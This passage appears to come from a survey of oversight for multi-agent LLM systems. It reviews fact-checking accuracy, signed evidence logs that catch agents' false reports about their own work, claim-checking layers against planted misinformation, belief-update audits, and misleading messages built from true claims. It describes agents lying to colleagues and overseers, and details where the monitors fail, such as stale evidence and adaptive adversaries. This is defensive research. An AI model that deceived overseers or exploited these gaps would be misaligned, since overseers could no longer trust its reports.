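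*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) measured how much accuracy drops when a model has to find evidence in a large collection. One model checked 293 claims by searching small stores that held only evidence selected by annotators. It also checked the same claims by searching about 21 million Wikipedia passages or, for real-world claims, 55 million passages from archived web pages. Accuracy was between 65% and 81% with the small stores, depending on the dataset, and 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections. The model had only 9 billion parameters, so a frontier model would probably do better in both conditions.

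Missing evidence may explain part of the drop. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the real-world claims, but the archive held all the cited pages for only 39.

The loss on the Wikipedia claims came from those whose correct verdict was "not enough information". The small stores often held nothing on the subject of such a claim, so that verdict was easy to reach. A search of 21 million passages nearly always returns something related, which the model may mistake for evidence. An overseer that searches the web could therefore mark too many yellow claims green or red.

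Pavlíček and colleagues let the model ask follow-up questions or choose its own searches, but neither recovered the lost accuracy.

The model also made mistakes even when it had the right evidence. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model retrieved a sentence that contradicts this and wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the verdict didn't match the reasoning, a consistency rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Verdicts were also somewhat unstable, with 20 changing when the researchers repeated identical requests for all 293 claims.

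Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found a similar loss of accuracy when other systems had to search for evidence. Replacing retrieved evidence with annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. They also found that how well a system does in one field is a poor guide to how well it will do in another. The best system on biomedical claims had an F1 of 0.70, averaged over the possible verdicts, but only 0.31 on climate claims from social media. On those climate claims, models trained to guess from the claim's wording alone did better than the systems that retrieved evidence, so using poor evidence can give worse results than using none.

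Models still check claims much more accurately with search than from memory, by 27 to 42 points in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026). But when open models answered sports questions from search-result snippets alone, 20% of the answers were out of date, compared with only 1 of 48 when they cited a page they had opened. Accuracy also varies greatly between search tools, from 11% to 90% on questions about recent news in *LiveNewsBench* (2026).

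### Which claims have evidence

An overseer inside a company often doesn't need the open web to check claims, because much of what agents tell each other is about the company's own records. The table sorts invented examples of agents' claims by what a checker could compare them with.

| Kind of claim | Example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public fact | Vendor A changed its chief executive in March | News reports, company filings |
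| Logged tool result | The outage database returned two entries | The stored output of the call |
| Statement about the task | The company needs a decision by Friday | The user's instructions, the contract |
| Statement about the sender's own work | I compared all five vendors | A log of the sender's actions, for part of it |
| Forecast | Vendor B will have fewer outages next year | None yet |
| Value judgement | Reliability matters more than price | None |

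Checking claims about logged tool results is most like the tests in which the checker already has the document. These claims still need checking, because an agent can misreport text it has just read. Hobbs and Hinson cite October 2026 figures from the company Vectara on how often models add unsupported content when they summarise a supplied document. The rate was between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from four leading developers.

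Statements about the task are easy to check if the overseer keeps the original instructions. Those instructions would help the overseer check whether the user or a contract set the purchasing agent's unexplained Friday deadline.

A log of the sender's actions can show that the sender opened five vendors' pages, but not that it compared them fairly. If the sender keeps the log, the overseer is still relying entirely on the sender's word.

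The checker can verify the facts behind a forecast and look at how the sender's earlier forecasts turned out, but it can only check a value judgement by asking whether the people in charge share it. The recommendation in c4 depends on both a forecast that Vendor B will be more reliable and a value judgement that this is worth the cost of moving.

Hobbs and Hinson's system lists forecasts and opinions in its reports without scoring them. Kekatos and colleagues mention a rating scale used by professional fact-checkers that has "uncheckable" as one of its five ratings. An overseer needs such a label too, because otherwise the yellow claims include both those nobody has checked yet and those nobody can check. Searching for evidence on uncheckable claims wastes money and may produce an unjustified verdict.

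Claims that something did not happen need special care in every category. An example is claim c3, that Vendor B has had no outages since approval. An empty search result supports this claim only weakly, but an empty outage log supports it strongly if the log records every outage.

### Where formal checking works

Checks are most reliable when a claim is a number that follows from filed records. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) checks answers to questions about US companies' financial reports. Companies file the figures in these reports with machine-readable tags for the item, period and unit. VeriFin looks up the tagged figures and takes the formula from a source other than the answer, such as the company's statement of which items make up a total. It then tests the answer with a solver, a program that decides whether a set of equations can all hold.

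For example, Apple's 2025 accounts list $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration. If an agent states that total operating expenses were v million dollars, the solver tests whether these conditions can hold together:

x₁ = 34,550, x₂ = 27,601, t = x₁ + x₂, |t − v| ≤ 0.5

The conditions can hold only if v is 62,151, allowing for rounding. VeriFin accepts the answer if they hold, rejects it if they don't, and abstains if it can't establish the figures or the formula.

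Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 600 questions of this kind and got 92 wrong. VeriFin accepted none of the 92 wrong answers, while four other methods accepted between 6 and all 92. With a sample this small, VeriFin's true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be about 3%. It accepted 455 correct answers but rejected 46 other correct answers. Hall and colleagues traced some of these rejections to simple mix-ups, such as comparing a correct 2025 answer with 2026 figures.

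The result doesn't hold for longer analyses. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that accepted one wrong answer in 596 decisions on the same kind of filing questions. On 357 multi-step financial analyses written by agents, the system accepted 90, of which 21 were wrong. It accepted only 69 of the 167 correct analyses. A language model acting as judge accepted 120 wrong analyses, compared with the system's 21.

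The kinds of mistakes the agents made explain much of the difference. Guan and colleagues had a model classify all 190 wrong analyses by their earliest error. That error was missing, wrong or unsupported evidence in 76% of the analyses, a wrong definition or method in 17%, and a mistake in arithmetic or accounting identities in only 1%. One agent used the wrong income table for Walmart and reported that income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. Redoing the calculation would not reveal that error. Formal checking therefore depends on an earlier, less certain judgement about which figures and formula the claim requires.

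### Messages that carry their own evidence

Ghosh's proof-carrying messages protocol, proposed in October 2026, covers an agent's statements about its own work. Every tool call goes through a signer, a service the agent can't control, which writes each event to a log. For important calls, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result instead of the agent. The log is structured so that others can detect any later change to an entry.

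When the agent writes to a colleague, it attaches the log entries that back its claims, and the signer signs the whole message. The receiver can check the signatures and entries in about a millisecond without contacting anyone. The current version covers four kinds of claim:

- An exact test command ran and succeeded.
- A named person approved a particular action.
- The agent connected to a particular web host.
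- The agent wrote a particular file with particular contents.

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, 712 of which contained lies of 16 types. A receiver using the protocol accepted 10 of the lies. One using plain A2A accepted all 712, and models of six existing protocols accepted between 504 and 712. The 10 lies accepted under Ghosh's protocol all relied on stale evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run, although someone had since changed the code and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited a version of a file that it had since overwritten.

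The protocol met two of the four targets that Ghosh set in advance. Claims that rested only on the agent's own report always stayed unproven, and two separately written verifiers agreed on every message. The protocol accepted 10 of 712 lies, missing the target of none, and proved 76 of 78 honest claims, missing the target of at least 99%. An earlier version had accepted 23 of 687 lies, including one in which a person had approved a $5 refund and the message asked for $50. Ghosh fixed several of the flaws and repeated the test on mostly the same messages, so the protocol may accept a higher share of lies that the test doesn't include.

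Signed log entries can't verify every claim. An entry proves that an event happened, but the situation may have changed since. It can't prove that something never happened, because the sender chooses which entries to attach. It also doesn't show what the sender intends, or whether a passing test suite checks anything useful. The receiver also has to trust the signer, and anyone who stole the signer's key could forge all of the evidence.

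For the vendor message, the protocol could prove that the purchasing agent connected to Vendor B's status page, but not c3, which claims an absence. It also would not make the agent attach the entry with the approval date.

### Choosing whom to believe

Evidence from outside the team raises the further problem of which sources to trust. Schlichtkrull makes source evaluation a separate step in the five-step defence against misleading content:

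1. Choose which claims to check. The agent can settle low-stakes or obvious claims cheaply and save searches for the others.
2. Retrieve evidence from more than one source, including earlier fact-checks, since false claims often recur.
3. Evaluate the sources by looking for evidence about their reliability, which takes a second search.
4. Reach a verdict, with fixed rules for cases where evidence is missing or conflicting.
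5. Explain the decision to the user, including why the agent trusted one source over another.

Schlichtkrull tested parts of this defence on 19 models. With no defence, the models passed along 88% of the misleading documents on average. A sentence refuting the document lowered this to 39%, a critical note about its source to 15%, and both together to 5%. The note about the source worked better than the refutation for every model.

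These figures show what the defence could achieve if its searches succeeded, because Schlichtkrull gave the models the refutations and source notes. Every document in the test was misleading, so the test did not measure how many honest documents the models would have dropped after a mistaken warning. Schlichtkrull reports that the best fact-checking systems of 2024 correctly verified only 60% to 65% of real-world claims.

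Kekatos and colleagues note that planted evidence can also change the verdicts of fact-checkers, including those that work claim by claim. An overseer should therefore prefer records that neither the sender nor its teammates can write to, and it should search for evidence itself instead of relying on the sender's citations. If it has to use the web, it should count pages that copy one announcement as a single source.

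It also helps to choose trusted sources before a dispute arises. According to *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026), DeVerna and colleagues found that models with web search still struggled to verify political claims unless they were given curated background material. A company can prepare such material for its own decisions. For c3, the company's own monitoring records would be a better source than Vendor B's status page, because Vendor B decides which outages appear there.

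## Does checking claims in transit stop false content from spreading?

Trusted records protect a team of agents only if something compares messages with them before delivery. Xie and colleagues put a software layer between agents to do this, and their experiments are the most direct test so far of splitting messages into claims. They first measured how far a single falsehood spreads without the layer, then how often the layer stopped it.

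### How far one falsehood travels

Xie and colleagues built teams of agents with six popular frameworks, which are software kits for connecting agents. They gave the first agent to act instructions containing a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89% did. Some teams had an agent assigned to review the others' work, but this didn't reliably stop the spread.

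In star-shaped teams, a falsehood planted in the central agent reached the whole team in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When it was planted in an outer agent, the infection rate was only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. This fits Abedini and colleagues' finding that an adversary at the centre does the most damage.

Their infection model also gives a rough idea of how good a layer has to be. As before, β is the chance that an agent passes the falsehood to a colleague in one round. Let δ be the chance that an agent holding it drops it, and let ρ (the spectral radius of the network) measure how densely the agents are connected. For five agents that all read each other, ρ is 4. When few agents hold the falsehood, it spreads if

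βρ > δ

For such a network, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so the left side is 1.48, about sixty times the right. To stop the growth by blocking alone, a layer would have to block about 98% of transmissions, bringing β below 0.00625. Blocking half of them only delays the outcome. A layer can also raise δ by getting agents to correct false claims they already hold.

These values are only a rough guide, because Xie and colleagues fitted them to how agents copied a meaningless codeword, which an agent can repeat without believing anything. The rule also fails for a one-way chain of agents, where ρ is 0. It predicts no growth there, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents on average.

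### What the layer does with a message

The layer compares each claim in a message with the confirmed part of its lineage graph, the running record of the team's claims. It marks the claim green if that part entails it, red if that part contradicts it, and yellow otherwise. A claim joins the confirmed part if confirmed claims entail it, or if a check against a designated outside source shows that it is true.

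The layer can then check a yellow claim by searching for evidence and asking a language model for a verdict. The strict policy checks every yellow claim, the balanced policy checks only those from agents that summarise, combine or decide, and the fast policy checks none. The layer passes on any unresolved yellow claim with a tag that marks it as uncertain. It also adds the claim to the graph as unverified, so the claim can't help to confirm anything else.

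If a claim is red, the layer returns the whole message to the sender, which gets a fixed number of retries. After that, the layer deletes any claims that are still red, tags those that are still yellow as high-risk, and delivers the message. This keeps one agent that won't fix its claims from halting the team.

A mistake in the confirmed part of the graph lets false claims that match it through as green and turns true corrections red. An accurate entry can do the same once it is out of date. If Vendor A has a third outage on Wednesday, an honest message reporting it may contradict Monday's entry unless both claims carry dates. All ten lies that Ghosh's protocol accepted also relied on evidence that was once true.

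### How often it worked

Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three of the frameworks: MetaGPT (where agents work in sequence), AutoGen (where they all read one conversation) and LangGraph (where a supervisor directs the others). The teams did 20 tasks in each of data analysis, competition mathematics and school science. In every run, the researchers inserted one message containing one false claim, worded as a plain statement, a routine work instruction or a security warning. They ran each combination twice, for a total of 1,080 runs per defence.

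A run counts as uninfected if the final result doesn't rely on the planted claim, and as usable if the team also completed the task. For comparison, the researchers tested self-review, in which each agent rereads and revises its own message before sending it.

| Defence | Uninfected | Uninfected and usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
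| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |

The last column understates how many tokens self-review needs, because it seems to average only over runs that ended well. An average self-review run used 13,212 tokens, and only about a third of the runs gave a usable result. With failed runs included, self-review used about 41,000 tokens per usable result and the fast policy used about 24,000. But the layer slows the team down. A task took 101 seconds on average with self-review, 150 with the fast policy and 215 with the strict one.

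The overall averages also don't show how much the wording mattered. This table gives the share of uninfected runs for each wording, averaged over frameworks and tasks.

| Defence | Plain | Work instruction | Security warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| Balanced | 98% | 90% | 91% |
| Fast | 97% | 80% | 92% |
| Self-review | 85% | 4% | 8% |

About 90% of runs with plainly worded falsehoods stayed uninfected without any defence, so self-review's 85% doesn't show that it protects against them. With the other two wordings, nearly every undefended run ended in infection, and self-review hardly changed that. The evidence for the layer therefore comes from its results on these two wordings. Those results also fit the idea that splitting removes persuasive packaging, since the layer did almost as well against a falsehood in a convincing frame as against a bare one.

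The layer was weakest in LangGraph. Against security warnings there, the strict and balanced policies each kept 76.7% of runs uninfected. The fast policy did worst against work instructions, with 58.3%. These figures are averages over three kinds of task, and some kinds had much worse results. On science questions with a security warning, the strict policy kept only 18 of 40 runs uninfected, while the fast policy kept 33. The strict policy may have done worse because its fuller check wrongly confirmed some of the falsehoods, which then counted as trusted, but Xie and colleagues mention only LangGraph's way of routing messages.

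They also adapted two existing defences that don't split messages. One replaces any message it judges unsafe with a placeholder, and the other restricts which agent may act after which. Both kept more than three quarters of runs uninfected, but only 11% and 16% of runs were also usable. Neither was designed for this task, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them. Still, a defence that discards whole messages can easily block the team's work along with a falsehood, which the layer mostly avoided.

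### What the layer loses without splitting

To find out which parts of the layer matter, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time under the strict policy.

| Part removed | Uninfected | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| Screening and verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| Blocking and return | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| The whole layer | 2.2% | 7,365 |

With no defence, 2.2% of runs stayed uninfected. This is about the rate for the two persuasive wordings alone, so the researchers probably left the plain wording out of this test. If so, the right comparison for the complete layer is the strict policy's 93% average on those two wordings.

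The paper gives the result without splitting as 40.0% ± 49.0. The 49.0 is the standard deviation, which describes how much single runs differ from each other. Any yes-or-no outcome that happens 40% of the time has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49, or 49 points. The average has a smaller margin of error, which with 90 runs, for example, would be about 10 points either way. The drop from 93% to 40% is too large to be chance.

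Removing splitting did less harm than removing screening or blocking, but this comparison isn't very informative. The layer has no basis for deciding what to block without screening, and if it never blocks anything, it is bound to perform like no layer at all. The version without blocking also used nearly five times as many tokens as having no layer.

It is also unclear why splitting helped so much. The layer's first check uses a small entailment model, which decides whether one text implies or contradicts another. The record neither clearly implies nor clearly contradicts a whole message that mixes true statements, a false one and a recommendation, so removing the splitting also makes the checker much less effective. Hu and colleagues found that splitting raised the accuracy of a weak checker and lowered that of a stronger one. The ablation shows that this layer needs short claims when it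 uses this checker. Xie and colleagues didn't test whether splitting is necessary in general, which would require giving a strong model the whole message and the same records and asking it to point out any conflict.

They did test the entailment model separately, on claims from real team logs plus some paraphrases and altered numbers that they wrote themselves.

| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims marked green | Green labels that were right |
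|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-small (the layer's default) | 71.2% | 2.3% | 80.0% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 82.7% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.8% | 20.5% | 43.8% |

The first check mainly needs to be cautious, because a wrong green label turns a falsehood into trusted evidence. By that standard, the small model does much better than GPT-4o mini, though not as well as its larger version. Xie and colleagues used the small one because their computing power was limited. But the percentages would fit a set of only 52 claims, 8 of which deserved a green label. If so, the 2.3% represents one mistake, and the 80% represents four right out of five.

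The table also leaves out how often each model missed a contradiction. An earlier version of the paper reported F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, of 0.477 for the small model and 0.772 for GPT-4o mini, which suggests the small model handled at least one label badly. If it often marks contradictions yellow, the strict policy can still catch them in the second check, but the fast policy will deliver them with a tag.

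### How hard the test was

Each run contained one planted falsehood, which Xie and colleagues define as a minimal statement that is wrong by itself. Splitting messages into claims is best suited to catching this kind of deception, because the layer would have nothing to mark red in a misleading message made only of true claims.

The researchers also built the knowledge base that the layer checked claims against. The fast policy never looks up a yellow claim, so it must have succeeded because falsehoods contradicted something already confirmed or because agents heeded the tags. If a company's records didn't cover a false claim, only the tags could help stop it from spreading.

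The adversary also did not react to the layer. Returning a message works well when an honest agent picked up a falsehood by accident, because the agent then learns the truth. An adversary would learn which claim failed and why, and could try again. The overseer could reduce this risk by counting each sender's rejections and giving reasons only to senders with few of them. Xie and colleagues leave adaptive adversaries for later work.

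They don't name the model that ran the agents. The language models they do name are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be harder to mislead and better at misleading others.

### Keeping labels attached

Under the fast policy, a claim must keep its "uncertain" tag as agents summarise each other's work. Cao and Dou (2026) tested a similar case in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They passed each of a set of claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts through five small open models in a row, with each model writing a summary for the next. The agents saw only text in one version of the test, while in the other each claim came with its support status, source, evidence and history.

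When the same model filled all five positions in the chain, 62.7% of the claims kept their meaning to the end without labels, compared with 96.95% with labels. Chains of five different models were less stable. Without labels, only 31.3% of claims kept their meaning, and 59% of the content in the final summaries consisted of unsupported additions.

Labels may account for only part of the effect. The agents with labels had to copy the claim into a field of a structured form, while the others wrote free summaries, and a form by itself discourages embellishment. Preserving a claim's meaning also doesn't make it accurate, because agents can pass on a false claim unchanged.

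The labels survived less well than the claims. Agents reproduced the full label correctly 84% to 94% of the time, depending on the stage. If these errors were independent, only about 60% of claims would keep a correct label through all five stages. An overseer should therefore store the labels outside the agents' text, as the lineage graph does, and reattach them at each delivery.

A label also warns about a claim without blocking it. Of the 712 lies in Ghosh's test, the receiver rejected 626 and accepted another 76 with an "unproven" label. Whether those 76 would do harm depends on what the receiving agent does with an unproven claim, which the test didn't measure.

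### Why early checks are easier

Falsehoods change form as agents work with them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted false numbers at the start of a chain of agents. The numbers turned into calculations, then prose, then approved conclusions, and became harder to detect at each step. The chance that they escaped detection was 24.6% at the first hand-off and 48.3% at the second. For example, a checker can easily compare "Vendor A had six outages" with a log, but once that claim has become "Vendor A's poor record makes renewal unwise", the checker must first work out which number the judgement rests on.

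Measurements taken along the chain can also mislead. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tracked claims as agents revised each other's answers. Cao and Dou report that, in this study, hallucination scores could fall while factual accuracy also fell slightly. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that fewer flagged claims late in a task mean the agents have corrected their errors.

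Xie and colleagues argue that late correction is also harder. They counted the rounds of faulty work that built up before a correction, and found 1.0 when it came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. This count would rise with any delay, so it shows how much work a team would have to redo, but it isn't evidence that agents resist correction.

### Correcting messages by inferring their goal

ARGUS, introduced in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025), rewrites false messages instead of returning them. A corrective agent monitors a limited number of channels, starting with those that lie on the most routes between agents. It goes through each message sentence by sentence, checks suspicious statements against the knowledge in its own model, and writes a persuasive correction. It also guesses the goal of the misinformation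 and, in the next round, moves to the channels whose messages most resemble that goal.

The lineage graph does not include this kind of guess about a goal. Guessing the goal can help the overseer connect statements that look harmless on their own and decide where to look next.

Li, Mi and colleagues tested ARGUS on 108 realistic tasks, planting misinformation in an agent's instructions, a shared document store or a tool. GPT-4o rated from 0 to 10 how far the final result served the misinformation's goal. The average was 1.28 without misinformation, 4.71 with it and 3.40 when ARGUS was added. The abstract gives the reduction as about 28%, while the introduction gives 38%, which fits the share of the increase that ARGUS removed. Teams completed 87% of tasks without misinformation, 71% with it and 78% when ARGUS was added, so the defence recovered less than half of the loss.

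Giving the corrective agent the true facts lowered the score only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.21. Preventing it from moving between channels raised the score to 4.30, which removed most of the benefit. Where an overseer reads may therefore matter more than how much information it has, at least when it can't read everything. The layer that Xie and colleagues built avoids this problem by reading every message, but this takes more computation.

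ARGUS has a serious gap when it checks claims about company business. Li, Mi and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts a model's existing knowledge, but training doesn't cover facts such as how many outages Vendor A had last quarter. Rewriting a message is also riskier than returning it to the sender. If the corrective agent is wrong, the receiver reads a false statement that the sender never made, in wording meant to persuade.

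### Logging what agents come to believe

A message does harm only if the receiver acts on it. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a check when a claim changes what an agent relies on. It defines a "belief" as a stored commitment that guides later actions, whatever goes on inside the model. Each belief has a record of its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source, and how open it is to manipulation.

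An update takes three steps. A language model proposes a change and cites evidence for it. Software then traces the evidence to its origin, so that a status page and a newsletter that copies it count as one source. Finally, the software accepts the change, shrinks it, holds it for more checks or rejects it. The largest change it allows in a belief's strength is

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, and r measures pressure in the message, such as urgency, appeals to authority or unsupported repetition. The constant η sets the scale. With η = 1 and u = 0.3, a low-pressure message with good evidence (Q = 0.9, r = 0.1) can move a belief by up to 0.57, while a high-pressure message with poor evidence (Q = 0.3, r = 0.7) can move it by up to 0.06.

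The purchasing agent's Friday deadline would raise r, which would limit how much its message could influence the agent that signs contracts. The same limit would apply to honest messages with real deadlines, unless the overseer checked the deadline first.

The software also keeps a history, so it can detect when many small changes add up to more confidence than the evidence justifies, which a program that checks each message separately would miss. In a test over four rounds, a GPT-4o mini agent received honest updates and 240 series of updates designed to make it overconfident. On its own, the agent stored an unsafe belief in 74 of the 240. A list of trusted sources reduced this to 24, and a trained classifier reduced it to 20. With the full system, the agent stored none, and the system blocked none of the 219 honest updates that the agent had accepted.

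When Li, Wang and colleagues removed the check for shared sources and the check on accumulated changes, the number went back to 74. But they had matched the honest and manipulative series on the number of apparent sources, the support from evidence and the stated reliability, so the remaining checks had little basis for telling them apart. The test shows that the two checks catch the patterns they were built to catch, but it doesn't measure how often those patterns occur in real teams.

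A second test sent deceptive requests to a single model that reads images and text, so it is less similar to messages between agents. It does show that stricter checking can block more harmless cases. Without a defence, 67.9% of the answers were unsafe. The belief system reduced this to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 2.5% of harmless cases. A language model that accepted or rejected each update let an unsafe answer through in 3.7% of the deceptive cases, but it blocked 25% of the harmless ones.

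Belief records could also help after a false claim has got past the checks. If the outage log turns out to be wrong, an overseer could look up every belief that cites it and reopen the decisions based on those beliefs. This works only if nobody has tampered with the records, and Li, Wang and colleagues list forged sources and corrupted registries among the cases still to be tested.

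## How can a message mislead when every claim in it is true?

Every claim in the purchasing agent's message is true, but the message can still mislead the agent that signs contracts. Suppose the signing agent initially thinks Vendor B is equally likely to never have outages or to have them as often as Vendor A. If it assumes that Vendor B's clean record covers a whole quarter, it should become 88% confident that Vendor B never has outages, because a vendor with Vendor A's outage rate would have none in a quarter only about 14% of the time. If it knows that the record covers nine days, it should be only 55% confident.

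Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one that the evidence and context warrant. The definition applies whether or not the statements are true, and regardless of the sender's motive. The reader is equally misled whether the purchasing agent is paltering or never looked up the approval date, and an overseer can act on the gap without proving intent.

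### Six ways to mislead

Yi sorted 2,052 misleading public messages by the main way each one misleads. Fact-checkers had investigated all of them, and about three quarters came from politicians or social media. For each type, the table gives its share of the messages, an invented example about the vendors, and a judgement of which tool could reveal it.

| Type | Share | Example | What could reveal it |
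|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported inference | 24.8% | Vendor A's outages followed its change of chief executive, so the change caused them | An argument graph, if it includes the warrant |
| Exaggeration | 22.8% | Vendor A is always down (it had two outages) | A claim list, if the wording is precise enough to check |
| Omission | 17.6% | Vendor B has had no outages since approval (nine days ago) | Neither, until someone supplies the missing fact |
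| Fabrication | 16.1% | Vendor A had six outages (the log has two) | A claim list |
| Wrong context | 11.2% | A genuine outage notice from 2023, presented as last quarter's | A claim list, if each claim keeps its date |
| Misattribution | 7.5% | The security team prefers Vendor B (Vendor B's sales staff said so) | A claim list, if each claim keeps its source |

Unsupported inference and omission, which need no false statement, make up 42% of the cases. The share could be quite different among agents' messages, because fact-checkers choose what to investigate and agents rarely write like politicians.

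A message can also combine several types. In one of Yi's examples, a post gave accurate figures for changes in US poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post encouraged readers to credit Trump's policies for a fall and blame Biden's for a rise, but said too little about the pandemic and temporary relief programmes. In an argument graph, an overseer could question the arrow from the figures to the conclusion about policy, but the graph would not show the pandemic.

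Yi also tested whether five models could identify the type from the claim and a short description of its context, without the fact-checkers' evidence. Claude Fable 5 did best overall. Its F1 was 0.65 for exaggeration and 0.58 for unsupported inference, but only 0.46 for omission and 0.41 for misattribution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.28 for omission, although it had apparently used the evidence to draft the reference labels, which people then checked. This suggests that its low score was due more to the missing evidence than to a lack of ability.

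The models were much better at predicting what a reader would conclude. Between 84% and 97% of their descriptions fully matched the reference. An overseer could therefore have a model write down the implied conclusion, then add it to the claim list. For the vendor message, the new claim would be "Vendor B is more reliable than Vendor A". Checking that claim requires comparing the two records, which would show that one of them is nine days long.

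The test is a poor measure of false alarms, because only 63 of the 2,216 messages in the full dataset were not misleading. Even Claude Fable 5 recognised those with an F1 of just 0.39. A model that expects deception can probably find a misleading reading of almost any message.

### True events in a false order

The order of true statements can also suggest a false cause. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike hit Amy, they broke up, and Amy later went to the cinema with John. Putting the cinema trip first makes it seem to have provoked the violence and shifts some of the blame to Amy, even though all three events happened.

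The MontageLie benchmark tests whether software detects a summary that keeps the original events but changes their order. It has 1,303 source texts, taken from books and television transcripts, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o mini wrote four false versions of each summary. The versions are harder when fewer pairs of events are in the wrong order, and the share ranges from 80–90% of pairs in the easy versions to 5–15% in the hardest. Annotators examined 200 false versions and found that nearly all of them kept the original events and changed the overall meaning.

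The software compares each summary with its source and gives it a score. The table gives the AUC, where guessing would be 50%.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o mini | 50.9% | 51.1% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, which checks whole sentences | 56.5% | 56.9% | 56.8% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o mini reading the whole summary | 68.8% | 66.4% | 63.2% | 58.6% | 64.2% |

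FActScore, which checks atomic facts, did no better than guessing. The same model did better when it read the whole summary, but was still unreliable. Nobody seems to have published results for newer models on this benchmark. Current models would probably score well above 64% on whole summaries, but a better model would not fix FActScore.

### Why a better checker would not help

Suppose an extractor turns a message into claims c₁ to cₙ, and a checker gives each claim a verdict v(cᵢ) of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A method like FActScore then averages the verdicts:

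S = [v(c₁) + v(c₂) + … + v(cₙ)] / n

If the checker judges each claim separately, reordering the claims changes no verdict. The sum S has the same terms, so it doesn't change either, and every false version gets the same score as the true summary it came from. Across the benchmark, the true and false summaries therefore have identical sets of scores, and a random true summary outscores a random false one as often as the reverse. With ties counted as half, the AUC is 50%, however accurate the checker is.

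Like an average, a rule that rejects a message if any claim is false gives the same result in every order. So does DF-QuAD, because it multiplies the supporters' terms together and a product doesn't depend on their order. An argument graph therefore helps only if reordering the claims changes which arrows the software draws. The result also doesn't depend on who sent each claim, so true fragments from several senders can pass in the same way.

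The proof assumes that the extractor gets the same claims from both versions. This assumption fails if a claim states the order of events, as in "Mike hit Amy after she went to the cinema with John", because a checker can mark that claim false. Zheng and colleagues suggest that AlignScore did slightly better than FActScore because it works with whole sentences instead of smaller facts. An extractor for agents' messages could therefore add a claim about order wherever the text implies an order.

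### Checking the order as well

Zheng and colleagues propose a method called DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions whose order doesn't matter, such as "Amy is a beautiful girl". A language model checks every fact against the source. It then sorts the correct events twice, once as the source presents them and once as the summary does. The order score, O, is 1 minus the share of event pairs that the two lists put in opposite orders. The full score is

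DoveScore = αEO + (1 − α)D

where E is the share of events that are correct, D is the share of descriptions that are correct, and α is the share of all the facts that are events.

In the example, the summary has three events and one description, all correct. It wrongly puts the cinema trip before both the violence and the break-up, so two of the three pairs of events are reversed and O is 1/3. With α = 3/4, the score is 3/4 × 1 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5. FActScore would give the same summary a perfect 1.

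With GPT-4o mini, DoveScore reached an average AUC of 65.3%, 14.8 points above FActScore but only 1 point above the same model given the whole summary. Checking the order of events therefore recovered the performance lost by splitting the summary into claims, but added little more. DoveScore may still be more useful to an overseer, because it can identify which events are out of order.

A random false summary still scores higher than a random true one about a third of the time. On the hardest versions, DoveScore's AUC was 57.9%, slightly lower than the 58.6% the model achieved by judging whole summaries. The formula partly explains this. If four fifths of the facts are events and a tenth of the pairs are reversed, the score falls by only 0.08. Two mistaken verdicts among 20 events would lower a true summary's score by the same amount. The formula also counts all pairs equally, although reversing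 one pair may shift the blame for a disaster while reversing another changes nothing.

Putting events in order should be easier for an overseer of agents than for software that reads novels, because logs have timestamps that ordinary code can compare. But the vendor message would pass a check of event order, because Vendor A's outages did follow its change of chief executive.

### When the facts don't support the conclusion

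An argument graph can show an unsupported inference only if it includes the warrant, the premise that links the evidence to the conclusion, which senders usually leave unstated. Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, found that letting models debate can help bring out unstated premises. Performance fell when models had to defend assigned positions, so an overseer should probably let its models change their minds.

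The hint about the chief executive depends on the warrant that outages after a change of leadership are usually caused by it. Once that warrant is on the graph, an overseer can ask whether Vendor A had fewer outages before March, or whether other vendors had trouble in the same months.

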